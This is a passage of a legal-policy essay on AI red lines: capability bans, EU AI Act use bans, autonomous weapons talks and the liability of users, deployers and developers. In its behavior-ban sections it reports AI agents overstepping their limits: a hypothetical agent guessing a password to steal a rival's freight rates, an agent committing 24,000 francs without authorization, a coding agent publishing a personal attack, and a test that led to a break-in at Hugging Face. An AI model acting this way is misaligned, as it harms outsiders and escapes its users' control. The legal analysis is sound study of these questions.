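Open weights raise a different problem, because a stranger can download the published model and fine-tune it (train it further). Until publication, the duty belongs to the original developer. Under the Sanders and Casar wording, that developer may already be in breach if the fine-tuning was easy. Under a ban that doesn't mention modification, the stranger becomes the developer of a new model and breaks the ban as soon as the model gains the banned ability. The stranger's state then has to act, and it may be far from the country where the model was first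 trained. The original developer can warn people and withhold its next model, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

The laws on compute place only light duties on fine-tuners. CSIS describes their duties under the EU Act as limited transparency obligations. SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuned models above 10^25 operations that cost at least $10 million. The MIRI draft would forbid further training of existing models above 10^23 operations and leave runs below 10^22 unsupervised. A set of 16 high-end Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in around a week. That might be plenty to teach an existing model one narrow, dangerous skill, so a capability ban would still have to cover the person who fine-tunes it.

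A developer has a duty to guard its model's weights against theft. CSIS found security requirements in every framework it compared except one that Anthropic had proposed. If the stolen model was lawful, the developer is responsible only for poor security, and the thief becomes a developer by adding the banned capability. If the model already had that capability, the developer was in breach before the theft, and the thief is also in breach for holding the model. The theft probably does not count as a release by the developer, since SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Publishing open weights plainly fits that definition, which includes making a model available for "modification" and "copying". Lending a model to an outside body mainly for evaluation does not. The developer should report the theft quickly. The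 EU's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The state where the thief keeps the model has to find and seize it, and the developer's host state can help with evidence.

Now take a company that trains one model in three countries, using 4 × 10^23 operations in each. Every part is below the MIRI draft's limit, but the total is 1.2 × 10^24. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that sets a model's parameters, without tying it to a place, so the best reading is that all three parts form one illegal run. Each of the three states would have to report its part in advance, and the treaty's technical body could add them up. A ban on the ability itself works differently. The ability may appear only in the last stage, in which case the third state hosts the breach although two-thirds of the work took place elsewhere. The company is bound wherever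 the work takes place, provided that each country has passed the ban. To close the gap, a drafter could give the duty to the company's home state as well as to every state where its chips run. (Some bills would also bind the cloud companies that rent out the chips.)

When a developer relocates, its old host can still punish past breaches and must police whatever stays behind, such as a subsidiary or a data center. If the developer moves to another member state, that state must prevent further training as soon as the company starts work there. The MIRI draft would also require 14 days' notice and official approval before the company could move its AI chips. If the developer moves to a country outside the treaty, that country has no treaty duty, but members would have to refuse most chip sales to it and at least not obstruct other members' measures against the project. The company could still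 rent chips inside member states over the internet, although inspectors would monitor them. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a ban with one large gap would probably not last long.

### States that host no frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer to license or inspect. Schwab and colleagues include France and Canada among them, because the estimated training compute of Mistral AI's and Cohere's models is below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A treaty like MIRI's would still require these countries to outlaw banned training within their borders and declare their large chip clusters. Those duties matter most if a developer tries to move there, but they don't give these countries control over the training of today's strongest models, which happens elsewhere.

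A state can instead control its own market. It could forbid importers to offer a model with the banned ability, forbid deployers to hold a copy, or refuse to buy from a developer that will not share its test results. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, binding duties mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that regulators already supervised. Outside the EU, none of them legally requires a developer to evaluate its model. The EU's duties cover foreign developers because they apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market.

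Schwab and colleagues report a dispute over whether market access can change the model itself. Some argue that developers can satisfy European rules with extra documents and sell an identical model everywhere. Others argue that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model, and that making a separate version for each market costs too much, so the code becomes a worldwide standard for the companies that signed it. Extra documents are less likely to satisfy a capability ban, because they do not remove the capability. The developer would have to change the model for everyone, build a second one or leave the market, and it would probably leave if the country were small.

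The host state can also make the decision for everyone else, including countries that rely on the models it restricts. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

### Who has to prove that a capability is absent

The main objection is that a developer cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model may fail a test because the testers prompted it badly. Several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues raised related problems with red lines for AI that automates AI research. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. Another expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". They also worried that a line drawn early would block useful work and that one drawn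 late would be useless. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part, so the interviews are better evidence of why researchers doubt red lines than of how many do.

There is still a good case for putting the burden on developers, as the Beijing scientists did. The developer decides whether to train the model, and it has the weights, the training records and the staff who know them. If the government had to prove that the ability was present, a company could protect itself by testing badly. The MIRI draft goes further and presumes that anyone who trains beyond its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

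This settles who should produce the evidence, but not how much is enough. If the law requires certainty, no developer can comply, and the law in effect bans all training of that kind. A legislature that wants that result should say so and set a compute limit, as MIRI proposes. A legislature that wants some training to continue has to specify the tests and the margin of safety, and accept that a model may pass and still be dangerous.

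Most researchers in the study by Field and colleagues favored transparency measures, and some preferred them to red lines. Reports would help a government learn what companies have built, but a company could file an accurate report and keep training.

The burden of proof can also differ between a license and a trial. A regulator can reasonably refuse a license until the developer produces convincing test results. A criminal court normally requires the prosecution to prove its case, and 20 years in prison for failing to prove that a model lacks a banned capability would be hard to defend. The law could reserve prison for training without a license, hiding test results or continuing after an order to stop, each of which a prosecutor could prove without establishing what the model could do.

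## Use bans: users, deployers and governments

A use ban forbids an act, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove what a model could have done. The ban has to bind whoever chooses what the system is used for. The same face-matching system can find a missing child in a railway station or follow a dissident through it, and the people running it, rather than its developer, decide which it does.

The person who operates an AI system doesn't always choose its purpose. Suppose a manager tells a clerk to run recordings of staff meetings through software that reads emotions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which interpret the bans in the EU's AI Act, the deployer is the company, which chose the purpose, rather than the clerk who ran the software.

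Governments usually choose the purpose when AI is used for mass surveillance, autonomous weapons or nuclear launch. Private firms may build the cameras or the targeting software, but few of them have a population to monitor or an army to deploy. A ban on these uses therefore binds the state directly, whereas a capability ban binds it mostly as a supervisor of others. A state that has promised never to let AI decide on a nuclear launch breaks that promise if its own forces hand over the decision, however well it supervises its companies. The state can be in breach even if it has no domestic statute on the matter, and because soldiers and police officers are organs of the state, nobody has to prove that the government directed their actions.

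A government that is banned from using AI for some purpose might still hire a contractor to do it. Drafters can prevent this by extending the ban to use on the government's behalf, as the AI Act does in its definition of law enforcement.

### Article 5 of the AI Act, verb by verb

Article 5 lists the AI practices that the EU prohibits. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* points out that Article 5 originally mentioned neither "providers" nor "deployers". A paragraph added in 2026 mentions the deployer, but only for two of the bans, so readers must still infer from the verbs who is bound by the rest. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system in the EU for the first time, free or for payment. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or starting to use one's own system. Providers normally do both, and deployers do the third thing that Article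 5 forbids, "use". PYMNTS argues that the first two verbs cover any company that does those things, whether or not it meets the Act's definition of a provider.

The EU amended the list in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current wording.

| Point | Practice | Forbidden acts |
|---|---|---|
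| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people into decisions that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Placing on the market, putting into service, use |
| (b) | Exploiting age, disability or hardship to distort behavior, with the same kind of harm | Placing on the market, putting into service, use |
| (ba) | Making realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent | Placing on the market, putting into service, use, on conditions that differ for each |
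| (bb) | Making child sexual abuse material | As for (ba) |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Placing on the market, putting into service, use |
| (d) | Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Placing on the market, putting into service for this purpose, use |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | As for (d) |
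| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | As for (d) |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | As for (d) |
| (h) | Identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions | Use only |

The words "for this specific purpose" in points (d) to (g) probably protect a company that supplies a general tool that a customer later uses for the banned purpose. Points (a) and (b) are stricter because they apply if the system has the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behavior. A company can therefore break some of these bans without intending to or knowing it, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* warns. In form, these two points are partly behavior bans, since the system itself "deploys" the manipulative technique.

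None of the rows includes "develop". The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service, so a laboratory may build a manipulative chatbot and experiment on it. The Act does cover testing in the real world. For example, the Commission says that a town that wants to try out facial recognition on volunteers in the street during carnival has to comply with the Act.

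Private individuals are mostly exempt as well. The Act has no separate category for users, and its definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional activity. However, the Commission does not consider crime a purely personal activity, so a fraudster working from home would still be a deployer.

A provider or deployer that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. National authorities have been able to enforce the article since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which calls the enforcement system "highly fragmented and decentralized".

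### Police cameras and the security exclusion

Point (h) is the clearest example of a ban that binds a government as user. It covers only the use of real-time biometric identification, so a company may sell the equipment to a police force without breaking Article 5. This makes sense because some police uses are lawful, and a seller cannot know in advance which search an officer will run. The police may use the equipment to search for a missing person or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

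Before the police can rely on these exceptions, the member state must pass a law that allows such use. The police force must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected. The supplier has few duties for now. Most systems used under an exception count as high-risk, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed suppliers' duties for high-risk biometric systems until December 2027.

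The Act does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This exemption depends on the purpose, regardless of who carries it out. If an intelligence agency hires a private firm to run live facial recognition to gather intelligence, the firm's work is outside the Act. If the police borrow the same cameras to look for a burglar, Article 5 applies to the search. A company that sells one system for both national security and policing must comply with the Act.

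The exclusion takes the gravest uses out of Europe's main AI law. Article 5 does not stop a member state from using AI to choose targets in a war, and its ban on live facial recognition does not bind an intelligence service watching a protest for reasons of national security. But the Commission notes that under EU case law a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. If someone managed to bring a case, a court could therefore examine whether the national security purpose was genuine.

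### What a provider must do about misuse

A deployer is responsible for any banned use, even one the provider could not have foreseen. An employer that uses a system to read its workers' emotions breaks point (f), and the provider's terms of use do not shift the employer's duty to anyone else, whether they allow or forbid the practice.

The European Commission derives a separate duty for providers from the words "placing on the market" and "putting into service". A provider should not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way or that customers are reasonably likely to put to a banned use. It should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse and exclude banned uses in its contracts. It should also explain to deployers how to use the system properly and what human oversight it needs.

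How much this requires of a provider depends on what it can know about its customers' use of the system. A company that offers a general-purpose system able to recognize emotions may not know whether a customer runs it in an office or in a clinic, where a medical exception might apply. It can forbid office use in its terms and give clear instructions. If it then learns, from a complaint or from checks on its own platform, that a particular customer is misusing the system, the Commission expects it to act. The Commission also says that checks for misuse should not amount to general monitoring of customers.

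The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of Article 5. The duty to build in safeguards is the part most open to challenge, because points (a) to (h) of the article don't mention safeguards. The Commission also says that courts should read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, and a provider's lawyers would cite that statement against the Commission.

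### The ban on sexual deepfake tools

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, put that duty into the law itself for one kind of misuse. It added points (ba) and (bb), bans concerning non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed either ban. The Council and the European Parliament both added them during the negotiations, and the Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026).

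They apply different tests to providers and deployers. A provider is in breach if it markets a system intended to make such material. It is also in breach if it markets a system that can foreseeably and repeatably make the material without significant technical modification, and it has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Such measures could include removing certain training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and letting people report abuse. A deployer is in breach only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material.

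Suppose an advertising agency uses an image generator that has no filters. The provider has probably broken the ban by releasing it, but the agency may keep using it to make shoe advertisements. If the generator produces an illegal image by accident, the agency is still not in breach. If a competitor bypasses another generator's safeguards to make an intimate image of a real person, the competitor is in breach. That generator's provider is not, as long as the safeguards were adequate and it responds properly once it learns of the bypass.

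This is better drafted than the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* example on the same subject, which left unclear whether it bound the user or the developer. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) also state that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. A model that could make the forbidden material is therefore lawful if its safeguards are good enough, whereas a capability ban would prohibit it regardless of safeguards.

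People will argue about what counts as "reasonable and adequate", especially for open-weight models. Under the Omnibus, what a provider must do after a safeguard fails depends partly on how it distributes its system, but open-source releases are not exempt. A person who extensively retrains a downloaded model to produce such images has probably made a "significant technical modification", so the original provider would not be responsible for the result. The original provider probably would be responsible if someone with no expertise could remove the safeguards in ten minutes.

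### Autonomous weapons

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Under the broad approach they are discussing, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. A group of government experts spent three years writing possible elements of an agreement. Its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

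An agreement based on those elements would bind the states that joined it, but which of them had to change their conduct would depend on which acts it banned. A ban on development binds the state that builds or commissions a weapon, even if it never fires one, while a ban on use binds the state whose forces fire the weapon, wherever they bought it. An exporter could therefore comply with a ban on use while selling the weapon to other states. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance* reports that in August 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed for bans and restrictions on *use*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November the Red Cross went further, asking states to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people,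 and to restrict both the development and the use of all others.

The experts' debates also show how duties would be divided between the states that develop weapons and the states that use them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks, records that early in 2026 some participants wanted to restore agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability to the draft. One delegation wanted to prohibit systems that don't allow meaningful human control. Engineers determine most of a weapon's predictability, so the duty to make it predictable falls mainly on the state that develops it. Control over an attack depends on what the commander knows about the weapon and whether there is time to stop the attack, so the duty to keep control falls on the state using the weapon and, in practice, on its officers.

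Commanders would not be parties to the agreement, so their governments would have to bind them through military law and orders. But commanders already have duties of their own under the laws of war. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to spare civilians, and it makes no exception for attacks planned with the help of software. It also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. A new agreement would mainly make these duties more specific.

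Before the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, support for negotiations was broad. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 parties to the convention, just over half of them. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee proposed a slower version, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

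The conference accepted neither. It gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, the campaigner Beatrice Fihn described the result as "pushing the can down the road".

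Fihn's description is closer to the legal position. "Elaborate" commits states to work on a text, so no state will have broken a promise if they still have no agreement in 2028. For now, a government that wants to build or use an autonomous weapon has to comply with the general laws of war, but not with any rules written specifically for such weapons.

### When a customer commits the banned use

A developer does not commit a banned use just because its customer does, but it can be liable for helping. How much help makes it liable depends on the country's law. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for American lawyers, explains that US criminal law generally requires that the helper intended the crime to succeed. Knowing about the crime, and even continuing to serve the criminal, is usually not enough.

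Two prosecutions over services used for crime had different outcomes. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies, and prosecutors alleged that it continued after repeated official warnings. The government dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge had reportedly doubted that it could prove intent. The conduct at Backpage, a classified advertising website, was much worse. Staff edited prostitution advertisements to hide what was for sale and coached customers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. The charge required an intent similar to that for assisting a crime, though it was technically a different offense. In a 2023 civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court held that a company does not aid terrorism merely by providing a general service that terrorists misuse.

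Just Security draws three considerations from the FedEx and Backpage cases: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around the crime. A company that sells the same chatbot to everyone looks like FedEx on all three, but it looks more like Backpage if it retrains a model for one customer's banned task and shows that customer how to get around the filters.

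Under this test, custom work for a government is riskier for a developer than a product for the general public. A developer that builds a system to track one ministry's political opponents gives detailed help to a single customer and designs the product around that customer's purpose, so it could hardly claim not to know what the system was for. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer helped commit a crime, and there may not be one if the ministry's surveillance is legal in its own country.

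Prosecutors can also charge a developer for its own recklessness, without proving that it meant to help anyone. Such charges have had little success against manufacturers. A jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the fuel tank of its Pinto car, although prosecutors argued that executives had known of the danger. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver and not the company. European law is stricter on this point, since a provider can break Article 5 by releasing a system with poor safeguards, whatever it intended.

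Contract terms fill some of the gap. A developer can prohibit mass surveillance in its terms of use and cut off a customer that breaks them. But normally only the parties can enforce a contract, and a developer that enforces this one loses a paying customer. The developer also has to detect the breach. It can look for signs of misuse when the model runs on its own servers, but it may see nothing when the model runs on a customer's private network.

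### Claude and the Maven system

The American military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, shows how little a developer may know about what its model is used for. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system supplied by Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

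Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

Under a ban on using AI to select and attack targets without human control, the United States would bear the duty, since its armed forces chose the purpose and ran the system. If a person really did make each final decision, the strike might not have broken such a ban. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so that rate doesn't prove that nobody thought about the school, but a ban would have to define how much thought counts as control. The ordinary duty to take precautions applied with or without AI.

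Palantir and Anthropic were less directly involved, because neither chose the target. Palantir supplied the whole system, so it was better placed than Anthropic to know how the military used it. A supplier can hardly intend a crime it does not know about, so ignorance protects a developer under the American test. However, if a developer deliberately avoids the facts, courts can treat this "willful blindness" as knowledge. A company that sells to an army has a more ordinary reason for not knowing, because armies do not usually show suppliers their targeting records.

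A drafter should therefore not rely on the developer to detect banned military uses. A duty to stop serving a government that breaks the ban has little effect if the developer never learns of the breach. It would be more useful to make the armed forces record what the system recommended and who approved it, and to let an inspector with a security clearance read the records. The developer's duty to stop service could then begin when the inspector reports a breach.

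### Governments enforcing bans on themselves

That inspector would probably work for the same government. The main weakness of a use ban on states is that the government that has to enforce the ban may be the one that breaks it. The Pentagon was responsible for investigating the Minab strike, and Newsweek reports that it had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

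Europe's bans have the same problem in a milder form. Each member state appoints the authorities that enforce Article 5 and decides whether its own public bodies can be fined. The EU's central AI Office has gained powers over many systems built on general-purpose models, but as Cuatrecasas notes, its exclusive powers do not cover systems used by law enforcement, so national authorities supervise the national police. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the bans against the EU's own institutions, but the maximum fine is €1.5 million, compared with €35 million or more for a company.

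Requiring a judge's approval before each use is the best protection in Article 5, because someone outside the police force makes the decision before any harm is done. But it works only if the police ask and the judge is free to refuse, and a government intent on mass surveillance may well control the judges already. A judge also cannot rule on a use that the government has classified as national security and never brought to court.

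Developers can sometimes act where courts do not, by refusing to supply a government or by withdrawing a model. This constrains the government when few companies make models good enough for the task. But it leaves a company's executives to decide what an elected government may do, when they cannot see most of the relevant evidence. The government can also turn to a competitor, use an open-weight model or build its own.

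## Behavior bans: choosing who answers for what a system does

A use ban binds whoever chose the forbidden purpose, but an AI system can break a behavior ban even if no one chose the forbidden act. Suppose a law bans AI systems from entering a computer system without the owner's permission. A clerk at an exporting company asks an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, to find the cheapest container shipment to Rotterdam. A software firm runs the agent on a model licensed from a developer. The agent guesses a password, reads a rival exporter's confidential freight rates and uses them to bargain with the shipping line.

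The agent committed a break-in, which the law forbids. The clerk only wanted a cheap container, the software firm offered a booking service, and the developer trained a general-purpose model. None of the three wanted a break-in, and perhaps none foresaw one, but the law still has to settle which of them answers for it.

### Conduct that nobody instructed

If the clerk had told the agent to break in, the clerk would answer for it, much as under a use ban. Cases in which an agent goes beyond its instructions are harder, and a court needs a way to recognize them. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts read the agent's log, the timed record of its prompts, actions and approvals, and examine the step that caused the harm. The court would ask whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within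 the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something irreversible, or something that affected outsiders, without asking first.

One of Yao's cases comes from a March 2026 New York Times report. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had not authorized the sponsorship, but it served his goal. Yao contrasts this with "autonomous drift", in which the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Yao's example is a companion chatbot that, over many conversations, begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm.

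Like the Davos sponsorship, the freight agent's break-in served its assigned goal, since a rival's rates help in finding a cheap container. A behavior ban covers this kind of conduct as well as conduct that serves a goal the agent picks up by itself. The difference matters mainly for the user, who has some say in how much freedom an agent gets to pursue an assigned goal but none over a goal it picks up by itself.

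### Comparing the user, the deployer and the developer

A drafter choosing among these parties should ask how much each controlled the agent's conduct, what each knew, whether each could pay for the harm, and what each would do differently if it bore the duty.

The clerk has the least control. A user writes the request and can sometimes approve or stop a step, but doesn't choose the model or what it can access. The clerk probably didn't know that the agent could guess passwords, and couldn't pay for much damage. If the law fined users for break-ins, careful clerks would stop using agents or approve every step by hand, and the next version of the model would be no safer.

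A user who gives a system more control has a weaker excuse for what it does. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it answer comments and write blog posts, and did not review this post. Yao would base the operator's liability on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs. The operator was both deployer and user, as is common among people who run agents at home.

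The software firm, as the deployer, decides which passwords the agent holds, which networks it can reach, when it has to ask for approval and whether anyone is watching. It knows what the agent is for and can read the logs, though it knows little about how the developer trained the model. Deployers range from banks that can cover a large claim to three-person start-ups that can't. A deployer that bore the duty could cut off an agent's access within hours.

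The developer has the most influence over what the model tends to do in situations its instructions don't cover. It has the training records and test results, and it can collect incident reports from all its customers. The largest developers also have more money to pay for violations than most of those customers, although a small laboratory that publishes an open-weight model may have almost none. A developer that bore the duty would have a reason to train and test its models against break-ins before release.

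### How far the developer should answer

One reason to put the duty on the developer is that only it can retrain a closed model. The software firm can instruct the agent not to break in and can block some routes, but it can't remove the agent's tendency to try. A single change by the developer also protects every customer. Without it, thousands of deployers would each have to discover the same flaw and work around it. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, relies on this reasoning. Its findings describe developers as having "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe.

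According to the same findings, developers use contracts to push liability onto customers who have little ability to test the model. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes customers that build applications on a developer's model as a "squeezed middle", exposed to claims from their own customers and often unable to recover the money from the developer.

The argument against holding the developer responsible is that a model's bad tendency does little harm until somebody gives it an opportunity. A model that looks for shortcuts is harmless without network access but dangerous if it has a list of passwords and nobody reads its logs. The developer may never learn that a customer connected the model to a shipping portal, and if the weights are open, it can't monitor or stop the agent. A law that made developers liable for all harm would also let deployers save money on supervision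 at the developers' expense.

The better rule is to divide the duty. The developer should answer for how the model tends to behave, and the deployer for the access and supervision it gave the agent. Each will blame the other after an incident, and a court will need good logs to decide between them. The division matters less when a developer runs its own agent, because one company then has both duties. OpenAI was in this position in the July 2026 test that led to a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

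### Negligence and defective products

Even without a behavior ban, existing law gives victims several ways to sue. The most general is negligence, in which the victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a foreseeable loss.

Proving that a developer didn't take enough care is difficult. An essay in Noema magazine argues that American developers are liable only if they skip well-established precautions that the victim can prove would have prevented the injury. A company that runs all the standard tests is therefore likely to escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. This is a serious weakness in the rule when it is applied to AI agents, since nobody has yet established a precaution that reliably stops them from exceeding their instructions.

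Foreseeability requires only that a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Several companies have published accounts of agents that took unauthorized actions, so a deployer can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. Yao accepts that harm of this general kind is foreseeable but replies that this shows only that somebody owed a duty. It doesn't help a court divide the fault between the developer and the deployer, since both could have foreseen the same harm.

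Under product liability, a commercial seller is strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of a defective product, so the victim has to prove the defect but not the seller's fault. The hard questions for AI are whether a model counts as a product and, if so, when it is defective. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, and Blycha and colleagues note that courts applying it must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

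The Future of Life Institute's product bill would settle both points for an American state. It declares a frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer. In deciding whether the model was defective, a court would consider whether a person could have understood what it was doing and stopped it in time. A stop button would not be a complete defense if nobody could realistically press it fast enough. Deployers and distributors would also be liable if they contributed to the harm, and the victim could collect full damages from any of them. A developer could avoid liability by proving that somebody else had substantially altered the model and that this caused the harm, but routine fine-tuning would not count.

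Yao reaches product liability in a more unusual way, by analogy with employment law. An employer normally pays for harm that an employee does at work, but not if the employee was on a "frolic", a private venture unrelated to the job. Yao treats an agent's drift as a frolic, which releases the user from liability. The law would then hold a human employee liable, but an agent can't pay, so Yao moves the liability to the developer for having designed a system that could drift without checking back with the user. The frolic rule supports releasing the user, but the case for holding the developer liable has to rest on the design defect alone.

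### Strict liability for catastrophes

A legislature can also impose liability without requiring proof of a defect. Courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which remain highly risky even when people take reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill of July 2026, would put the development, training and release of frontier models in that category. Developers would have to pay for catastrophic harm however careful they had been, and could not argue in their defense that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

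The bill covers only catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness in 500 people, property damage above $1 billion in a year, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The break-in at the rival exporter would fall far short of this definition. The suggested compute threshold is the same as California's, so the bill would apply only to developers that carry out the very largest training runs. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

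The bill would exempt deployers and users, though they could still face claims under other laws. The Future of Life Institute's product bill instead makes deployers share the liability. The two bills are compatible, since the first covers disasters that a small company could never pay for and the second covers ordinary injuries. But a legislature should decide deliberately whether to exempt deployers, because an exemption gives them less reason to supervise agents in the cases that could cause the most harm. It should also fix the wording of the exemptions, which refer to "high-capability" models, a term the bill never defines.

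Strict liability is also limited by what a developer can pay. The catastrophe bill doesn't require insurance, so if a disaster's damages exceeded the company's assets, victims would recover only part of their losses, and the company would have little financial reason to guard against damage it couldn't pay for. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting a registry for AI agents, argue that strict liability for deployers may leave companies unable to use agents at all unless there is a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

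### Treating the agent's act as the company's own

An employer is liable for its employees' wrongs even when it did nothing wrong itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents acting on behalf of the people who designed or used them. The victim of the break-in would then need to show only that the agent was doing the software firm's work.

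A court could reach a similar result more simply by treating the system and the company behind it as one actor. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case was easy because the chatbot was dealing with the airline's customers on the airline's behalf. A court would find it harder to treat the freight agent's break-in as the developer's own act, since the developer had no dealings with the exporter or its rival.

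California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, focuses on the company's own conduct in a suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. It seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the case yet.

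NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes Bonta's summary of the law: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." This states a duty well because it binds the people who build and test, takes effect before anyone gets hurt, and doesn't depend on what the system intended.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has also barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted.

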